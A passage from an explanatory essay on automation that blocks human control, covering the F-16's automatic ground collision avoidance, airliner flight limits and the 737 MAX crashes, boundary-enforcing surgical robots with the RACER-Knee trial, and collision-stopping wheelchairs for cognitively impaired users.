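Earlier systems used the aircraft's height as the trigger, but no single height suits every dive. A jet that pulls out of a 55-degree dive at a steady 5 g loses about 440 metres at 400 knots and 1,150 metres at 650 knots, not counting the height it loses while rolling upright. A trigger height low enough to avoid false alarms in the slower dive would be too low to prevent a crash in the faster one.

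To decide when the automatic recovery should begin, Burns's team had pilots fly at the ground at many different angles. The pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact, so the team set the recovery to begin when the pilot has only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left to react. A pilot who is awake and knows where the ground is will normally have pulled up before then, so one who has not is almost certainly in trouble, and by that point there is no longer time to escape unaided.

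In May 2016, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system saved a student pilot in the Arizona Air National Guard. The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) describes the recording. The student blacked out in a turn of up to 8.4 g, and the jet dived from 17,000 feet with its afterburner on. The instructor, in another aircraft, called "Two, recover!" three times and got no response. The jet was 55 degrees nose down and doing about 650 knots when the software began the recovery at around 8,700 feet. The instructor could not tell whether the student or the software had pulled up until reviewing the recording.

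The pilot can end a recovery at any time, so Auto GCAS is a block with an override. The override carries some risk, because a pilot who is conscious but disoriented may feel that a correct recovery is wrong and cancel it.

Pilots can also add to the recovery. The first pilot the system saved pulled 7 g and levelled off about 1,300 feet higher than the autopilot would have alone. Pilots who realise they are disoriented can start the same manoeuvre early, using what the Air Force calls the Pilot Activated Recovery System.

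The software cannot move the throttle, so it may fail to pull the aircraft out of a dive if recovery requires less power, as The Aviationist points out.

### Why preventing the crash ranks third

Shapiro lists three requirements for Auto GCAS in order of priority. First, it must do no harm, which means it must not make the aircraft go out of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or endanger either. Second, it must not interfere with low flying, ground attacks, air combat or close formation. Third, it must prevent collisions.

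This order follows from the rarity of the crashes the system is meant to prevent. Suppose 640 F-16s, roughly the number due to get the system, each fly 200 times a year, and 2.6 of them hit the ground each year, the average in Fabara's figures. That is one crash in about 49,000 flights. If the software pulled up needlessly on one flight in 100, there would be about 490 needless pull-ups for every crash it could prevent. A sudden 5-g pull-up in close formation can itself cause a collision. If more than one in 490 of these pull-ups caused a collision, and each collision destroyed one aircraft, the system would destroy more aircraft than it saved.

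Pilots would also switch off Auto GCAS if it interfered with their flying, as they did with the warnings. If half of them did, half of its benefit would be lost. Waiting until the last moment to take control appears to lose much less. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 ground crashes.

According to Shapiro, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure. That record is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1 in 560, at 95% confidence. It also covers only whether the recoveries worked, not how often pilots in ordinary service get a recovery they didn't need, and the makers' published tallies of saves don't show that either.

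Doing no harm is harder when other aircraft are nearby, because a pull-up that avoids the ground may lead into one of them. AFRL has developed a companion system to prevent mid-air collisions, which make up about 24% of F-16 losses. The aircraft exchange data to coordinate their paths, each using one of nine manoeuvres. One of these locks the controls so that neither pilot can turn towards the other aircraft. A system that combines ground and mid-air protection has to prioritise one danger when the two require opposite commands. AFRL reported that the combined version was ready except for a data link with enough speed and encryption for use in service.

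### Who counts the saves

In the most recent count, Tal Galaor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, told a conference that Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), published on 2 December. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the same numbers, while AFRL lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both organisations developed the system, so neither count is independent.

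Even so, these counts are more convincing than a carmaker's count of heeded warnings would be, because the recovery starts so late that few of these pilots could have escaped without it. Some might have, since at least one was conscious and pulling on the stick.

The Air Force had expected the system to save 14 aircraft and 10 pilots over the remaining life of the F-16, and it has already saved more than 10 pilots. There were four saves by the middle of 2016 and ten by July 2020, but only two in the six years since. Pilots may be having fewer close calls, or the makers may be slow to update the total. Kevin Price, an AFRL specialist and former F-16 pilot, said that Auto GCAS had "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" for the F-16 models that first received it.

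Auto GCAS cannot work without electricity. In 2023, an F-16 partly lost power and crashed into a field in South Korea (Cohen, 2024, *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea*). According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the trouble began 11 seconds after takeoff, and within another 30 seconds the aircraft lost its inertial navigation and Auto GCAS. Auto GCAS did not cause the crash, but it was unavailable during an emergency close to the ground.

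More air forces want the system. Israel is about to fit it to its F-16s, and the US Navy plans to install it on two of its carrier aircraft, according to Aviation Week. Taiwan has been waiting since 2019. One of its F-16s crashed into the sea in January 2026, and its air force then wrote to the US Air Force's chief of staff asking for faster work. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) explains that Taiwan's older jets have analogue flight computers, which need digital parts to run the software. The completion date has slipped from 2026 to 2028.

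### Qantas flight 72

Auto GCAS had a clear test for danger because its map showed where the ground was. The limits built into airliners rely more on sensors on the outside of the aircraft, which can freeze, break or give false readings.

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth. The aircraft had three units that measured its speed, height and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. When that angle gets too large, the wing stalls, meaning that it loses much of its lift. To prevent this, the flight-control computers push the nose down if the angle is too large.

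In its 2011 final report, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that one of the three units had started sending bursts of false data. The unit labelled some altitude figures as angle of attack, so the computers read 37,000 feet as an angle of about 50 degrees when the real angle was around 2 degrees.

Airbus had prepared for a faulty unit. The computers compared the readings from all three units, and if one jumped away from the others, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. This dealt with nearly every kind of error. However, a second false reading could get through if it came just as the 1.2 seconds ran out, and on this flight that happened twice. The aircraft pitched down and dropped 650 feet, throwing unbelted passengers into the ceiling. Less than three minutes later, it dropped another 400 feet. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

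The captain pulled back on the sidestick as soon as the nose went down, but at first nothing happened. The crew had no procedure for this failure and no quick way to cancel the computers' command. They diverted to Learmonth, on the west coast of Australia, and landed. Airbus later gave crews instructions for switching off a unit that failed like this and rewrote the part of the software that compares the readings.

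The Bureau knew of no other such dive in 28 million flight hours by the A330 and the closely related A340. If the stall limit prevented even one fatal crash in that time, it did more good than harm.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has bigger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing had to mount them further forward. At a high angle of attack, they tend to lift the nose. Boeing wanted the aircraft to handle like earlier models, so it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack was too high, with the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It could do this for almost ten seconds at a time. If the pilot corrected it, MCAS could begin again five seconds later.

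Each aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight and did not check it against the other.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesian investigators concluded that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated it. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times with the electric switches that adjust the tail, then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

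This had also happened on the same aircraft the day before, with different pilots. They turned off the tail's electric motor with two cutout switches, as the checklist for a runaway tail required, and flew on to their destination. A third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit helped them. None of these pilots knew about MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals.

The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had more information, since Boeing had sent out instructions after the first crash. On 10 March 2019, the reading from their left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after takeoff. They used the cutout switches, but that also turned off their own electric control of the tail. The only other way to move the tail was a hand wheel, which they couldn't turn because the air pressed too hard on the tail at that speed. They switched the electric control back on, and MCAS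 pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people.

Investigators disagree about parts of this second crash. Ethiopian investigators attributed the false reading to an electrical fault, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) thought that something, probably a bird, had hit the sensor. The NTSB also said that the Ethiopian report gave too little attention to what the crew did, including leaving the engines at takeoff power, which made the hand wheel harder to turn.

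So the pilots did have an override, but it took several steps, and using it late caused a new problem. On older 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the tail from moving in the direction that pushes the nose down. Boeing removed that protection for MCAS because a pilot close to a stall may well be pulling back, and MCAS was supposed to work at that moment. As a result, pulling back, the most natural reaction to a mistaken block, no longer cancelled it.

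Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted nose-down movement and respond within about four seconds. In 2019, the NTSB found that the simulator tests behind this assumption were flawed because they reproduced only that movement. A failed sensor also makes the column shake, falsely warning of a stall, and sets off alerts that the speed and height displays disagree. The pilots in both crashes had to identify the deadly problem among these other warnings.

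The 737 MAX returned to service in the United States after November 2020 with different software. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It pushes the nose down only once each time the angle gets too high, and never by more than the pilot can counter by pulling on the column. Pilots must also practise the failure in a simulator. Two sensors aren't enough to identify which one is wrong, so a single fault now disables MCAS for the rest of the flight. This is reasonable, since pilots rarely get near the angle at which they would need it.

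### When the sensors agree and are wrong

With a third sensor, the computers can reject a faulty reading, but only if the other two are right. In November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 was climbing away from Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze in the same position, and the computers rejected the working sensor. At about 31,000 feet they lowered the nose, and the captain could stop the descent only by holding the stick well back, by which time the aircraft had lost some 4,000 feet. The crew contacted engineers on the ground, switched off one of the units that processed the readings, and got normal control back. Nobody was hurt. European regulators then ordered that crews learn a procedure for switching off the limit in such cases.

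Switching a limit off can be dangerous too. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447, an A330 over the Atlantic. When the readings stopped agreeing, the autopilot disconnected and the computers switched off the stall limit, as Airbus had intended. One of the pilots pulled the nose up. The limit would normally have kept this from causing a stall, but without it the aircraft stalled and fell into the ocean, killing all 228 people on board. Pilots most need their manual flying skills at such moments, and Walsh (2026) reports in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* that a US safety committee has linked fading hand-flying skills to fatal crashes.

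In a more recent case, on 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 suddenly pitched down on its way from Cancún to Newark, and several people needed hospital treatment. A month later, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in one of the flight-control computers and recalled about 6,000 aircraft. Most needed only an earlier version of the software. Airbus's explanation involves corrupted data rather than a stall limit reacting to a false angle, so the dive may not count as a mistaken block. Still, checking the sensors against each other is not enough, because a fault can also occur after the sensors have measured correctly.

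### Limits that hold and limits that yield

In normal operation, an Airbus pilot can move the sidestick as far as it will go, and the computers will still keep the aircraft within fixed limits. The aircraft won't exceed 2.5 g with the flaps up, bank beyond 67 degrees, or reach the angle at which the wing stalls. These limits are hard constraints as long as the sensors and computers work.

The Boeing 777 has soft limits. When the plane banks past 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back. Near a stall, the control column becomes heavier and shakes. A pilot can override both limits by continuing to push or pull, so they are haptic guidance combined with warnings.

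Airbus's best argument is that its design helps in emergencies near the ground, such as when a mountain appears ahead and the pilot needs all the lift the wing can give. In an Airbus, the pilot can pull the stick all the way back at once, and the computers will hold the wing just short of a stall. In a Boeing, the pilot has to pull until the column starts to shake and then keep it there, because pulling too gently loses height and pulling too hard stalls the wing.

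At low speed, the Airbus limit of 2.5 g takes nothing away from the pilot, because no airliner's wing can produce that much lift. The maximum lift grows with the square of the speed. At 1.3 times the stalling speed, which is typical of an approach to land, it is 1.3², or about 1.7 g. The limit begins to restrict the pilot only at about 1.6 times the stalling speed.

Boeing's best argument against a hard limit is that a pilot may need to exceed it to avoid hitting the ground. Regulators require an airliner's structure to withstand 1.5 times its normal limit, which gives 3.75 g for a limit of 2.5 g. An aircraft diving at 20 degrees and 200 metres per second needs about 160 metres of height to level out at 2.5 g, but only about 100 metres at 3.5 g. A pilot 120 metres above the ground would gladly risk a bent wing to pull 3.5 g, but a hard limit of 2.5 g would prevent it.

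A similar case occurred in February 1985, though with more height to spare, when a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine over the Pacific, rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet. The crew pulled out at about 5 g, roughly twice the limit. The aircraft lost pieces of its tail but landed in San Francisco with all 274 people alive. Supporters of hard limits can fairly reply that an Airbus would probably not have rolled over in the first place, as long as its sensors were working and its computers had not dropped the limits.

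The ditching of a US Airways A320 on the Hudson River in January 2009 is evidence both for and against limiting a pilot's control. After geese disabled both engines, Captain Chesley Sullenberger glided the aircraft down to the water at low speed, and everyone survived. The NTSB found that the software's stall limit let him pull the stick fully back without danger of stalling. It also found that in the last seconds the same software damped his commands to raise the nose, so the aircraft hit the water harder than it might have.

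Simulators can compare the two designs directly, but the choice of emergencies largely determines the result. Terrain escapes would favour Airbus, whose pilots have less to judge, while sensor faults would favour Boeing, whose pilots can override a mistaken limit. A fair comparison would need both in realistic proportions, but they are so rare that nobody knows those proportions well.

Judging by the accidents, Airbus's limits are the better choice when the sensor readings are right, because a slow aircraft near the ground is a more common emergency than a dive that only a 3.5 g pull-up can stop. When the readings are wrong, the pilots' strength matters less than how quickly they can remove the limit. The Lufthansa crew needed advice from the ground to remove it. The Ethiopian crew found the right switches, but these cut off electric control of the tail as well as MCAS. On the 777, a single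 cockpit switch disconnects the main flight computers and leaves the pilots with direct control.

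## Surgical robots that stop the tool at a boundary

In a knee replacement, the surgeon cuts away the worn ends of the bones and replaces them with metal and plastic parts. A cut that goes too deep permanently removes healthy bone, and a saw that runs past the edge of the bone can cut a ligament. Some surgeons therefore share the tool with a robot arm that keeps it inside a boundary. According to the University of Warwick's *Robotic assisted knee replacement gives the same patient outcomes*, surgeons use robots in 6% of knee replacements in the UK, 16% in the United States and 42% in Australia.

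Blocking is easier in surgery than in an aircraft because the saw moves slowly and can stop at almost any moment without harm, and a scan shows the shape of the bone in advance. But the boundary, like an airliner's stall limit, depends on measurements that can be wrong.

### How the surgeon and the robot share the tool

In hands-on robotic surgery, as Petersen (2016) defines it, the surgeon moves the tool by pushing on the robot that holds it, and can feel through the tool what it touches.

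The boundary is planned on a three-dimensional model of the knee made from a CT scan. The surgeon positions a model of the implant on it, and the software calculates the volume of bone to remove. The edge of that volume is the boundary, which engineers call a virtual fixture or an active constraint. The robot then has to find the same volume in the patient's leg. In this step, called registration, the surgeon typically touches points on the exposed bone with a probe, and the software finds the shift and rotation that best fit those points to the model.

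*Active-constraint robots* (Harris, Davies and Jakopec, 2006), a patent, describes how the Acrobot, an early system that grew out of research at Imperial College London, stops the tool at a boundary. Clamps hold the leg still, and a sensor in the handle measures how hard the surgeon pushes and in which direction. Far from the boundary, a light push is enough to move the arm, at a speed proportional to the force. As the tool gets closer, the software makes the arm stiffer and less responsive. At the boundary, pushing harder no longer produces a command to move. If the tool gets past the boundary anyway, the motors push it back towards the nearest permitted point.

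The gradual stiffening prevents vibration. The computer takes a moment to respond, so if resistance began only at the boundary, the surgeon could easily push the tool past it before the motors reacted. The motors would then throw the tool back into the free zone, where nothing resists it, and the cycle would repeat.

Distance from the boundary is a crude measure of danger, because the surgeon often has to cut close to it and parallel to it. Harris and colleagues propose projecting a line from the tool in the direction the surgeon is pushing and basing the resistance on where that line meets the boundary. The F-16's recovery software projects the aircraft's path for the same reason.

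Stryker's Mako, now the most widely used system, uses a camera to follow markers on pins in the bones. The boundary moves with the bones, so the leg doesn't need to stay clamped. Barbella (2022) describes Mako as first resisting, then sounding a warning, and finally stopping the tool if it goes beyond the planned area.

### How stiff the boundary can be

The simplest boundary acts like a spring. The force F that pushes the tool back is proportional to x, its depth past the boundary:

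F = K·x.

*Haptic Virtual Fixtures for Robot-Assisted Manipulation* (Abbott, Marayong and Okamura, 2007) points out that a boundary of this type has to let the tool in a little before it can push back. How far the tool goes depends on the boundary's stiffness, which is the force it pushes back with for each millimetre the tool moves past it. If a surgeon pushes with 20 newtons, about the weight of two kilograms, and the stiffness is 1 newton per millimetre, the tool sinks 20 millimetres past the boundary before the forces balance. A boundary that soft is only haptic guidance. At 10 newtons per millimetre the tool goes 2 millimetres too far, and at 100 it goes 0.2 millimetres, which for most bone cuts is as good as a block.

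Even then, the block is only as strong as the motors. The Acrobot's motors can push with at most about 80 newtons. Their resistance rises by 100 newtons for each millimetre past the boundary, so they reach their limit at 0.8 millimetres, and a surgeon who pushes harder will keep going. Harris and colleagues chose weak motors as a safety measure. A motor that no surgeon could overpower would be more dangerous to the patient if it failed.

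The other restriction on stiffness is stability. A computer measures the tool's position at intervals of T seconds and holds the force constant in between. While the tool moves in, the force lags behind that of a real spring. While it moves out, the force stays too high for a moment. The boundary therefore returns more energy than the surgeon put into it. In *Stability of Haptic Displays*, Weir and Colgate give a simple estimate of the excess. A tool moving at speed v covers a distance vT between measurements, which adds energy of ½K(vT)². Friction in the arm, if it grows in proportion to speed with a coefficient b, removes bv²T in the same interval. The boundary stays stable as long as friction removes at least as much as the sampling adds:

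½K(vT)² ≤ bv²T, which gives K ≤ 2b/T.

If an arm has friction of 5 newtons for each metre per second and measures its position 1,000 times a second, the boundary's stiffness can be at most 10 newtons per millimetre. A stiffer boundary may make the tool buzz against it. To reach 100 newtons per millimetre, the engineer has to measure position ten times as often or increase the friction tenfold. Extra friction makes the arm harder to move everywhere, although the motors can cancel some of it while the tool is away from the boundary.

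A different design can enforce the boundary without a spring. Sun, Kramer and Rosen (2024), in *A Safety-Focused Admittance Control Approach for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, worked with exoskeletons, robots that a person wears or holds on to. Their software calculates a target motion from the person's push and removes any part that would cross the boundary before sending the command to the motors. Used alone, this hard constraint stops a fast movement abruptly, so Sun and colleagues put a springy boundary just inside the hard one.

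This approach suits robots whose gears are so stiff that pushing on the arm does not move it directly. But a very rigid arm would keep the surgeon from feeling the forces between the cutter and the bone, so Harris and colleagues built the Acrobot to move easily by hand when its motors are off.

### The Acrobot trial

*Hands-on robotic unicompartmental knee replacement* (Cobb, Henckel and colleagues, 2006) reports a small trial, the first randomised test of this idea in knee surgery. The 27 patients needed a new joint surface on only one side of the knee. Surgeons operated on 13 knees with the Acrobot and 15 with conventional instruments. The researchers used CT scans to measure the angle between the thigh bone and the shin bone, seen from the front.

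All 13 knees in the robot group were within 2° of the plan, compared with 6 of the 15 in the conventional group. If the robot made no difference, all nine misses would fall in the conventional group by chance in about one of every 1,400 such trials. But 13 successes are still compatible with a failure rate of one in five. HospiMedica's *Robot-Assisted Surgery Found More Accurate* (2006) reports that the operations took "a few minutes longer" with the robot.

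Patients notice pain, stiffness and whether they can climb stairs, rather than a degree or two on a scan. At six weeks and three months, the robot group's scores on these outcomes showed only a trend towards better results. Henckel, Alsop and colleagues (2012) found a much bigger gap later, in *Seven year follow up of a PRCT of robot assisted uni-compartmental knee*. The robot group averaged 183 on the Knee Society Score, where 200 is best, and the conventional group averaged 138.

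That comparison covers 11 patients in each group. It leaves out three patients from the conventional group who needed a second operation because of pain, and one from the robot group who needed one after an injury. Including them would probably have widened the gap. But Henckel and colleagues used a paired t-test, which is meant for matched pairs of measurements, not two separate groups of people, so their significance levels are unreliable. With so few patients, two or three bad knees can also change an average a lot.

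### The RACER trials

The best evidence so far is RACER-Knee, a trial that compared Mako with conventional instruments for total knee replacement. Its results appeared in August 2026 and covered 339 patients, 33 surgeons and 10 UK hospitals. To keep patients from learning which operation they had received, the researchers gave everyone the same CT scan, and surgeons made small sham cuts in the conventional group where the robot's marker pins would have gone (Vaishya, 2026, *RACER-Knee Trial*).

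Surgery with the Mako robot was more accurate, leaving the line from hip to ankle an average of 2.0° from the plan, compared with 2.8° without it. On a shin 40 centimetres long, that 0.8° difference moves the ankle about 6 millimetres.

The robot made no clear difference to patients. The main measure was the Forgotten Joint Score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher the less a person is aware of the artificial joint. HealthDay's *Robotic Arm Assisted TKR Offers Similar Outcome to Conventional TKR* (2026) reports average scores after a year of 49.2 with the robot and 50.2 without. After adjustment, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 7.5 points worse with the robot to 4.5 points better. The trial was large enough to detect a difference of 12 points. Pain and walking were also similar, and 16 patients in each group had a serious adverse event.

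The robot added 10.5 minutes to the average operation and about £950 to its cost. Stryker paid the extra cost of the robotic operations but had no part in the analysis.

One explanation is that surgeons do not know exactly where an implant should go. Edward Davis, one of the trial's two chief investigators, said that more understanding of the ideal position is needed. Each surgeon in RACER-Knee used their preferred alignment method, and a boundary only helps surgeons carry out their own plan more exactly. The gain in accuracy may also be too small to feel, or may matter only for the few knees that conventional surgery leaves badly out of line. If better alignment makes implants last longer, the benefit could take years to appear, and the researchers will follow the patients for ten years.

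Other studies have found that patients do better with the robot. *Robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty with MAKO is associated with improved functional outcomes* pooled six studies with 542 patients and found an advantage of 5.6 points on the same score at one year, but results varied between the studies far more than chance would explain. Guerreiro, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten joint score one year after robot-assisted total knee arthroplasty*, reviewed the records of 181 patients and found scores of 72.5 with the robot and 61.8 without. However, those patients were not randomly assigned. People who know that a robot helped with their operation may also expect more of the new knee and rate it accordingly. RACER-Knee removed that influence, so it deserves more weight. Even an advantage of 5.6 points would be less than half the difference that RACER-Knee was designed to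 detect.

RACER-Knee tested only one robot and one make of implant. Bollars, Nathwani and colleagues report a benefit after one year from a handheld robot that works without a scan, though they call their results preliminary (*Imageless handheld robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty showed better clinical outcomes*). *Robotic arm-assisted versus conventional unicompartmental knee arthroplasty* (2017) reports that Mako improved implant position and the way patients walked in a single-centre trial of partial knee replacement with 139 patients.

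A sister trial, RACER-Hip, aimed to recruit 378 patients for hip replacement with or without Mako. Its ISRCTN registry entry, *Comparing the clinical and cost-effectiveness of robotic assisted total hip replacement* (2021), lists no results yet.

These trials compare one kind of block with another, because in conventional surgery the surgeon usually cuts through slots in metal guides fixed to the bone, which also restrict the saw. They show whether surgeons place implants better with a software boundary than with metal guides, but provide little evidence of how often the boundary prevents injury to a ligament or an artery. If conventional surgery injured a ligament or an artery in 1% of patients, RACER-Knee's conventional group would have had about two such injuries, too few to show whether the robot prevents them.

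### When the boundary is in the wrong place

If a stiff boundary is in the wrong place, it guides the saw precisely along the wrong cut. The boundary can be misplaced because the scan was blurred, the patient moved during it, or the surgeon touched the wrong points during registration. A registration that is off by 1° tilts every cut by 1°, which changes the depth by about 1.2 millimetres across a knee 70 millimetres wide. Raising the stiffness from 10 to 100 newtons per millimetre reduces the overshoot in the earlier example from 2 millimetres to 0.2, but does not correct the registration error.

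RACER-Knee suggests that such errors matter more than any give in the arm. If the arm let the saw cut 0.2 millimetres too deep on one side of the knee, the cut would tilt by less than 0.2°. The average knee in the robot group was ten times as far from the plan. Registration errors probably account for some of that deviation, and the saw blade flexing, the implant settling on the bone, and errors in measuring the result may also contribute.

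The system can easily detect when someone steps between the camera and the markers, and it can then sound an alarm or switch off the cutter. But if someone knocks a marker so that it shifts on the bone, the software may register this as leg movement and shift the boundary. The surgeon can catch this error by touching a reference point on the bone with the probe and checking whether the screen shows it in the right place.

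According to RACER-Hip's registry entry, the pins themselves can break the bone or cause an infection, in fewer than 1 patient in 1,000.

What the surgeon notices depends on which way the boundary has moved. If it is too tight, the arm stops the saw while there is still bone to remove, but the surgeon can feel this mistaken block and see the uncut bone. If it is too loose, the arm offers no resistance as the saw enters healthy bone or a ligament, and the only safeguard left is the surgeon's eyes and hands. The surgeon can still prevent the harm by not pushing, since these arms do not cut by themselves.

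If the robot blocks the tool by mistake, the surgeon can repeat the registration, change the plan, or put the robot aside and finish with conventional instruments. The Acrobot stands on a trolley that staff can unclamp from the operating table and wheel away in an emergency. These steps take minutes. A patient under anaesthetic can usually wait that long, but the pilots of the 737 MAX did not have that much time.

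Pushing through the boundary is a worse option. Abbott and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot guided people's hands along a curve. The guidance made them more accurate when they followed the curve. When the task required them to leave it, as it would if the path were in the wrong place, they had to push against the robot. The stronger the guidance, the longer they took, and they also made slightly more errors. Abbott and colleagues conclude that designers may need to leave users enough control to make up for a badly placed boundary. Adjustable stiffness would help, but a surgeon who turns it down everywhere loses protection where the boundary is right.

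### Warnings near a protected structure

Navigation systems use the same scan, registration and camera, but they only inform the surgeon. A screen shows the tool's position on the model of the bone, and some systems beep or change colour when the tool nears a structure the surgeon wants to protect.

A warning works badly during the cut itself because the surgeon has to work right at the boundary. Suppose the tool moves at 10 millimetres per second and the surgeon takes 0.4 seconds to react to a beep. The tool travels 4 millimetres in that time, so the beep has to start at least that far before the boundary. It would then sound through the last 4 millimetres of every correct cut, and the surgeon would soon learn to ignore it. A display can be more precise than a beep, but the surgeon has to look away from the wound to read it. An arm that checks its position 1,000 times a second lets the tool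 move only 0.01 millimetres between checks.

A warning makes more sense for a nerve or an artery a centimetre beyond the cut. The tool should not need to go there, so an alarm would be rare and would usually indicate a real problem. A warning also does less harm than a block if the software has the wrong position for the nerve.

Few studies directly compare navigation with robots that stop the tool. OrthoEvidence's *Functional and radiological outcomes of computer-assisted and handheld robotic total knee arthroplasty* (2026) summarises a trial that randomly assigned 220 patients to surgery with navigation or with a handheld robot. Its main outcomes were knee function and measurements from images. Neither would show how often surgeons overran a warning, or how often the robot stopped them when it should not have.

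### Tissue that moves

Bone keeps the shape it had in the scan, and clamps can hold it still or markers can track its movement. Imperial College London's *Active constraints for robot-assisted neurosurgery* calls this environment "uncharacteristically rigid" for surgery. The US clearance for an earlier version of Mako, as Innolitics reproduces it, covers only procedures in which surgeons can match rigid bony structures to a CT model.

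Soft tissue shifts when the surgeon cuts or pulls it, and the heart and lungs move all the time, so a boundary based on yesterday's scan may be centimetres out. The software can try to track the tissue and move the boundary with it. However, *Dynamic frictional constraints in translation and rotation*, by Bowyer and Rodriguez y Baena, describes how a moving boundary can push the tool even when the surgeon is holding it still. If the wall of the heart swells and carries the boundary 2 millimetres past a resting tool, a boundary stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre produces a push of 20 newtons. If the tracking is wrong, that push may drive the tool into the tissue the boundary was supposed to protect.

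Researchers have proposed boundaries that act through friction instead of a spring. Friction can only oppose movement, so it cannot set the tool moving, but it also cannot move the tool out of the way when tissue comes towards it. Holding the tool still is nearly always safe in a clamped knee, but in this case it could tear the tissue.

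## Powered wheelchairs and guide robots that can refuse a command

If a surgical robot stops the saw by mistake, the surgeon can finish the operation with conventional instruments. A powered wheelchair user who can't walk or push a manual chair has no such fallback. If the chair stops in a corridor and won't go forward again, the user has to wait there until somebody comes. The stop injures nobody, but it takes away the mobility the chair is meant to provide.

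The case for a block is also different here, because many people who need a powered chair can't get one unless it has a block. In *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments*, How, Wang and Mihailidis (2013) estimated that about 65% of residents in Canadian institutions for older people have cognitive impairments. Poor attention, memory or impulse control can make a driver dangerous, so some institutions ban powered chairs and others test each resident's driving. Residents who fail depend on staff to push them.

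If a care home won't accept a wheelchair that only warns, one that blocks only needs to be better than no wheelchair. Five needless stops a day would annoy a good driver, who gains little from the system, but a resident who would otherwise wait for a nurse before every trip might gladly accept them.

### Chairs that prompt, stop or steer

Car drivers often have too little time to act on a warning, but wheelchairs are slow enough to remove most of that problem. At 0.3 metres per second, a speed researchers have used in care homes, a warning 60 centimetres from a wall leaves two seconds before the chair reaches it, and the chair could easily warn earlier. The harder part for many residents is noticing the warning, understanding it and finding the right direction on the joystick.

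*Intelligent Wheelchairs for Cognitively-Impaired Older Adults in Long-Term Care*, by Viswanathan, Little and colleagues, reviews four chairs that researchers tested with cognitively impaired residents. All four stopped before hitting an obstacle or on touching one, so the review can't show how many collisions a warning alone would prevent. Two residents using one chair followed 56% and 77% of its correct spoken prompts about which way to turn, while six residents using another followed between 89% and 99%. The first chair gave the right advice only 63% of the time and the second 87%, which fits the Berlin finding that people heed reliable alarms more, although the chairs and tasks also differed.

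Of the six residents, the two who felt sure of the route rejected more than 93% of the wrong prompts, while the four who were less sure followed between 25% and 60% of them. The residents who most needed directions were therefore the worst at spotting bad ones. A third chair used lights to show which way was clear, but residents found the lights hard to understand and tended to push the joystick at random until the chair moved.

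How and colleagues built the chair with the less reliable prompts. A camera measures the distance to whatever is in front, and the software blocks only the joystick directions that lead towards an obstacle. If the chair stays stopped for about two seconds, a voice suggests turning left or right. In laboratory tests, the chair stopped on all 100 approaches to a wall, a walking frame, a cane or a person, and never stopped in 20 runs with nothing in the way. Twenty runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to 14%. The chair also moved at only 0.16 metres per second in the tests, a speed at which it would take more than five minutes to travel a 50-metre corridor.

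Five residents joined the trial that followed, and two finished it. Each drove a course with foam walls five times with the system and five times without. One made 1 of 10 right turns without a collision when driving unaided, and all 10 with the system. The other drove 7 of 10 straight stretches without a collision when unaided, and all 10 with the system. Some collisions still happened with the system, partly because the camera didn't cover the sides or rear. Neither resident completed the course faster with the system, and one took longer, but both rated the driving as less demanding.

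When a chair stops, its user still has to get away from the obstacle. How and colleagues' survey of earlier systems includes a chair that 18 adults with physical or cognitive disabilities drove around a household course. Some of them couldn't finish when the chair only prevented collisions, but all of them did when it also shared the steering. Users with high cognitive ability sometimes fought against the help. Another chair guided its user along preset paths but let them steer off to avoid obstacles. Five people with cerebral palsy or brain injuries who had been unable to drive a powered chair alone could all drive with its help.

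The largest trial here, *SWADAPT1* (Leblong, Fraudet and colleagues, 2021), tested a prototype with 23 regular wheelchair drivers who had no cognitive disorders. The researchers chose them because they would stay in control if the prototype failed. The prototype stopped the chair about 15 centimetres from an obstacle straight ahead and steered around one approached at an angle. On the hardest of three circuits, 61% of the drivers hit something without assistance and 39% with it. With assistance, the average number of collisions per driver fell from 2.0 to 0.65, and the circuit took about 3% longer.

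On that circuit, 11 drivers had fewer collisions with the system on, 7 had the same number and 5 had more. Of the 9 drivers who had no collisions unaided, 4 had at least one with the system on. This may be chance, or it may be because drivers had only five minutes to get used to a chair that changed their steering. The system also detects only things that rise above the ground, not holes or kerb edges, so it would presumably not stop at the top of a staircase.

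### Doorways and tables

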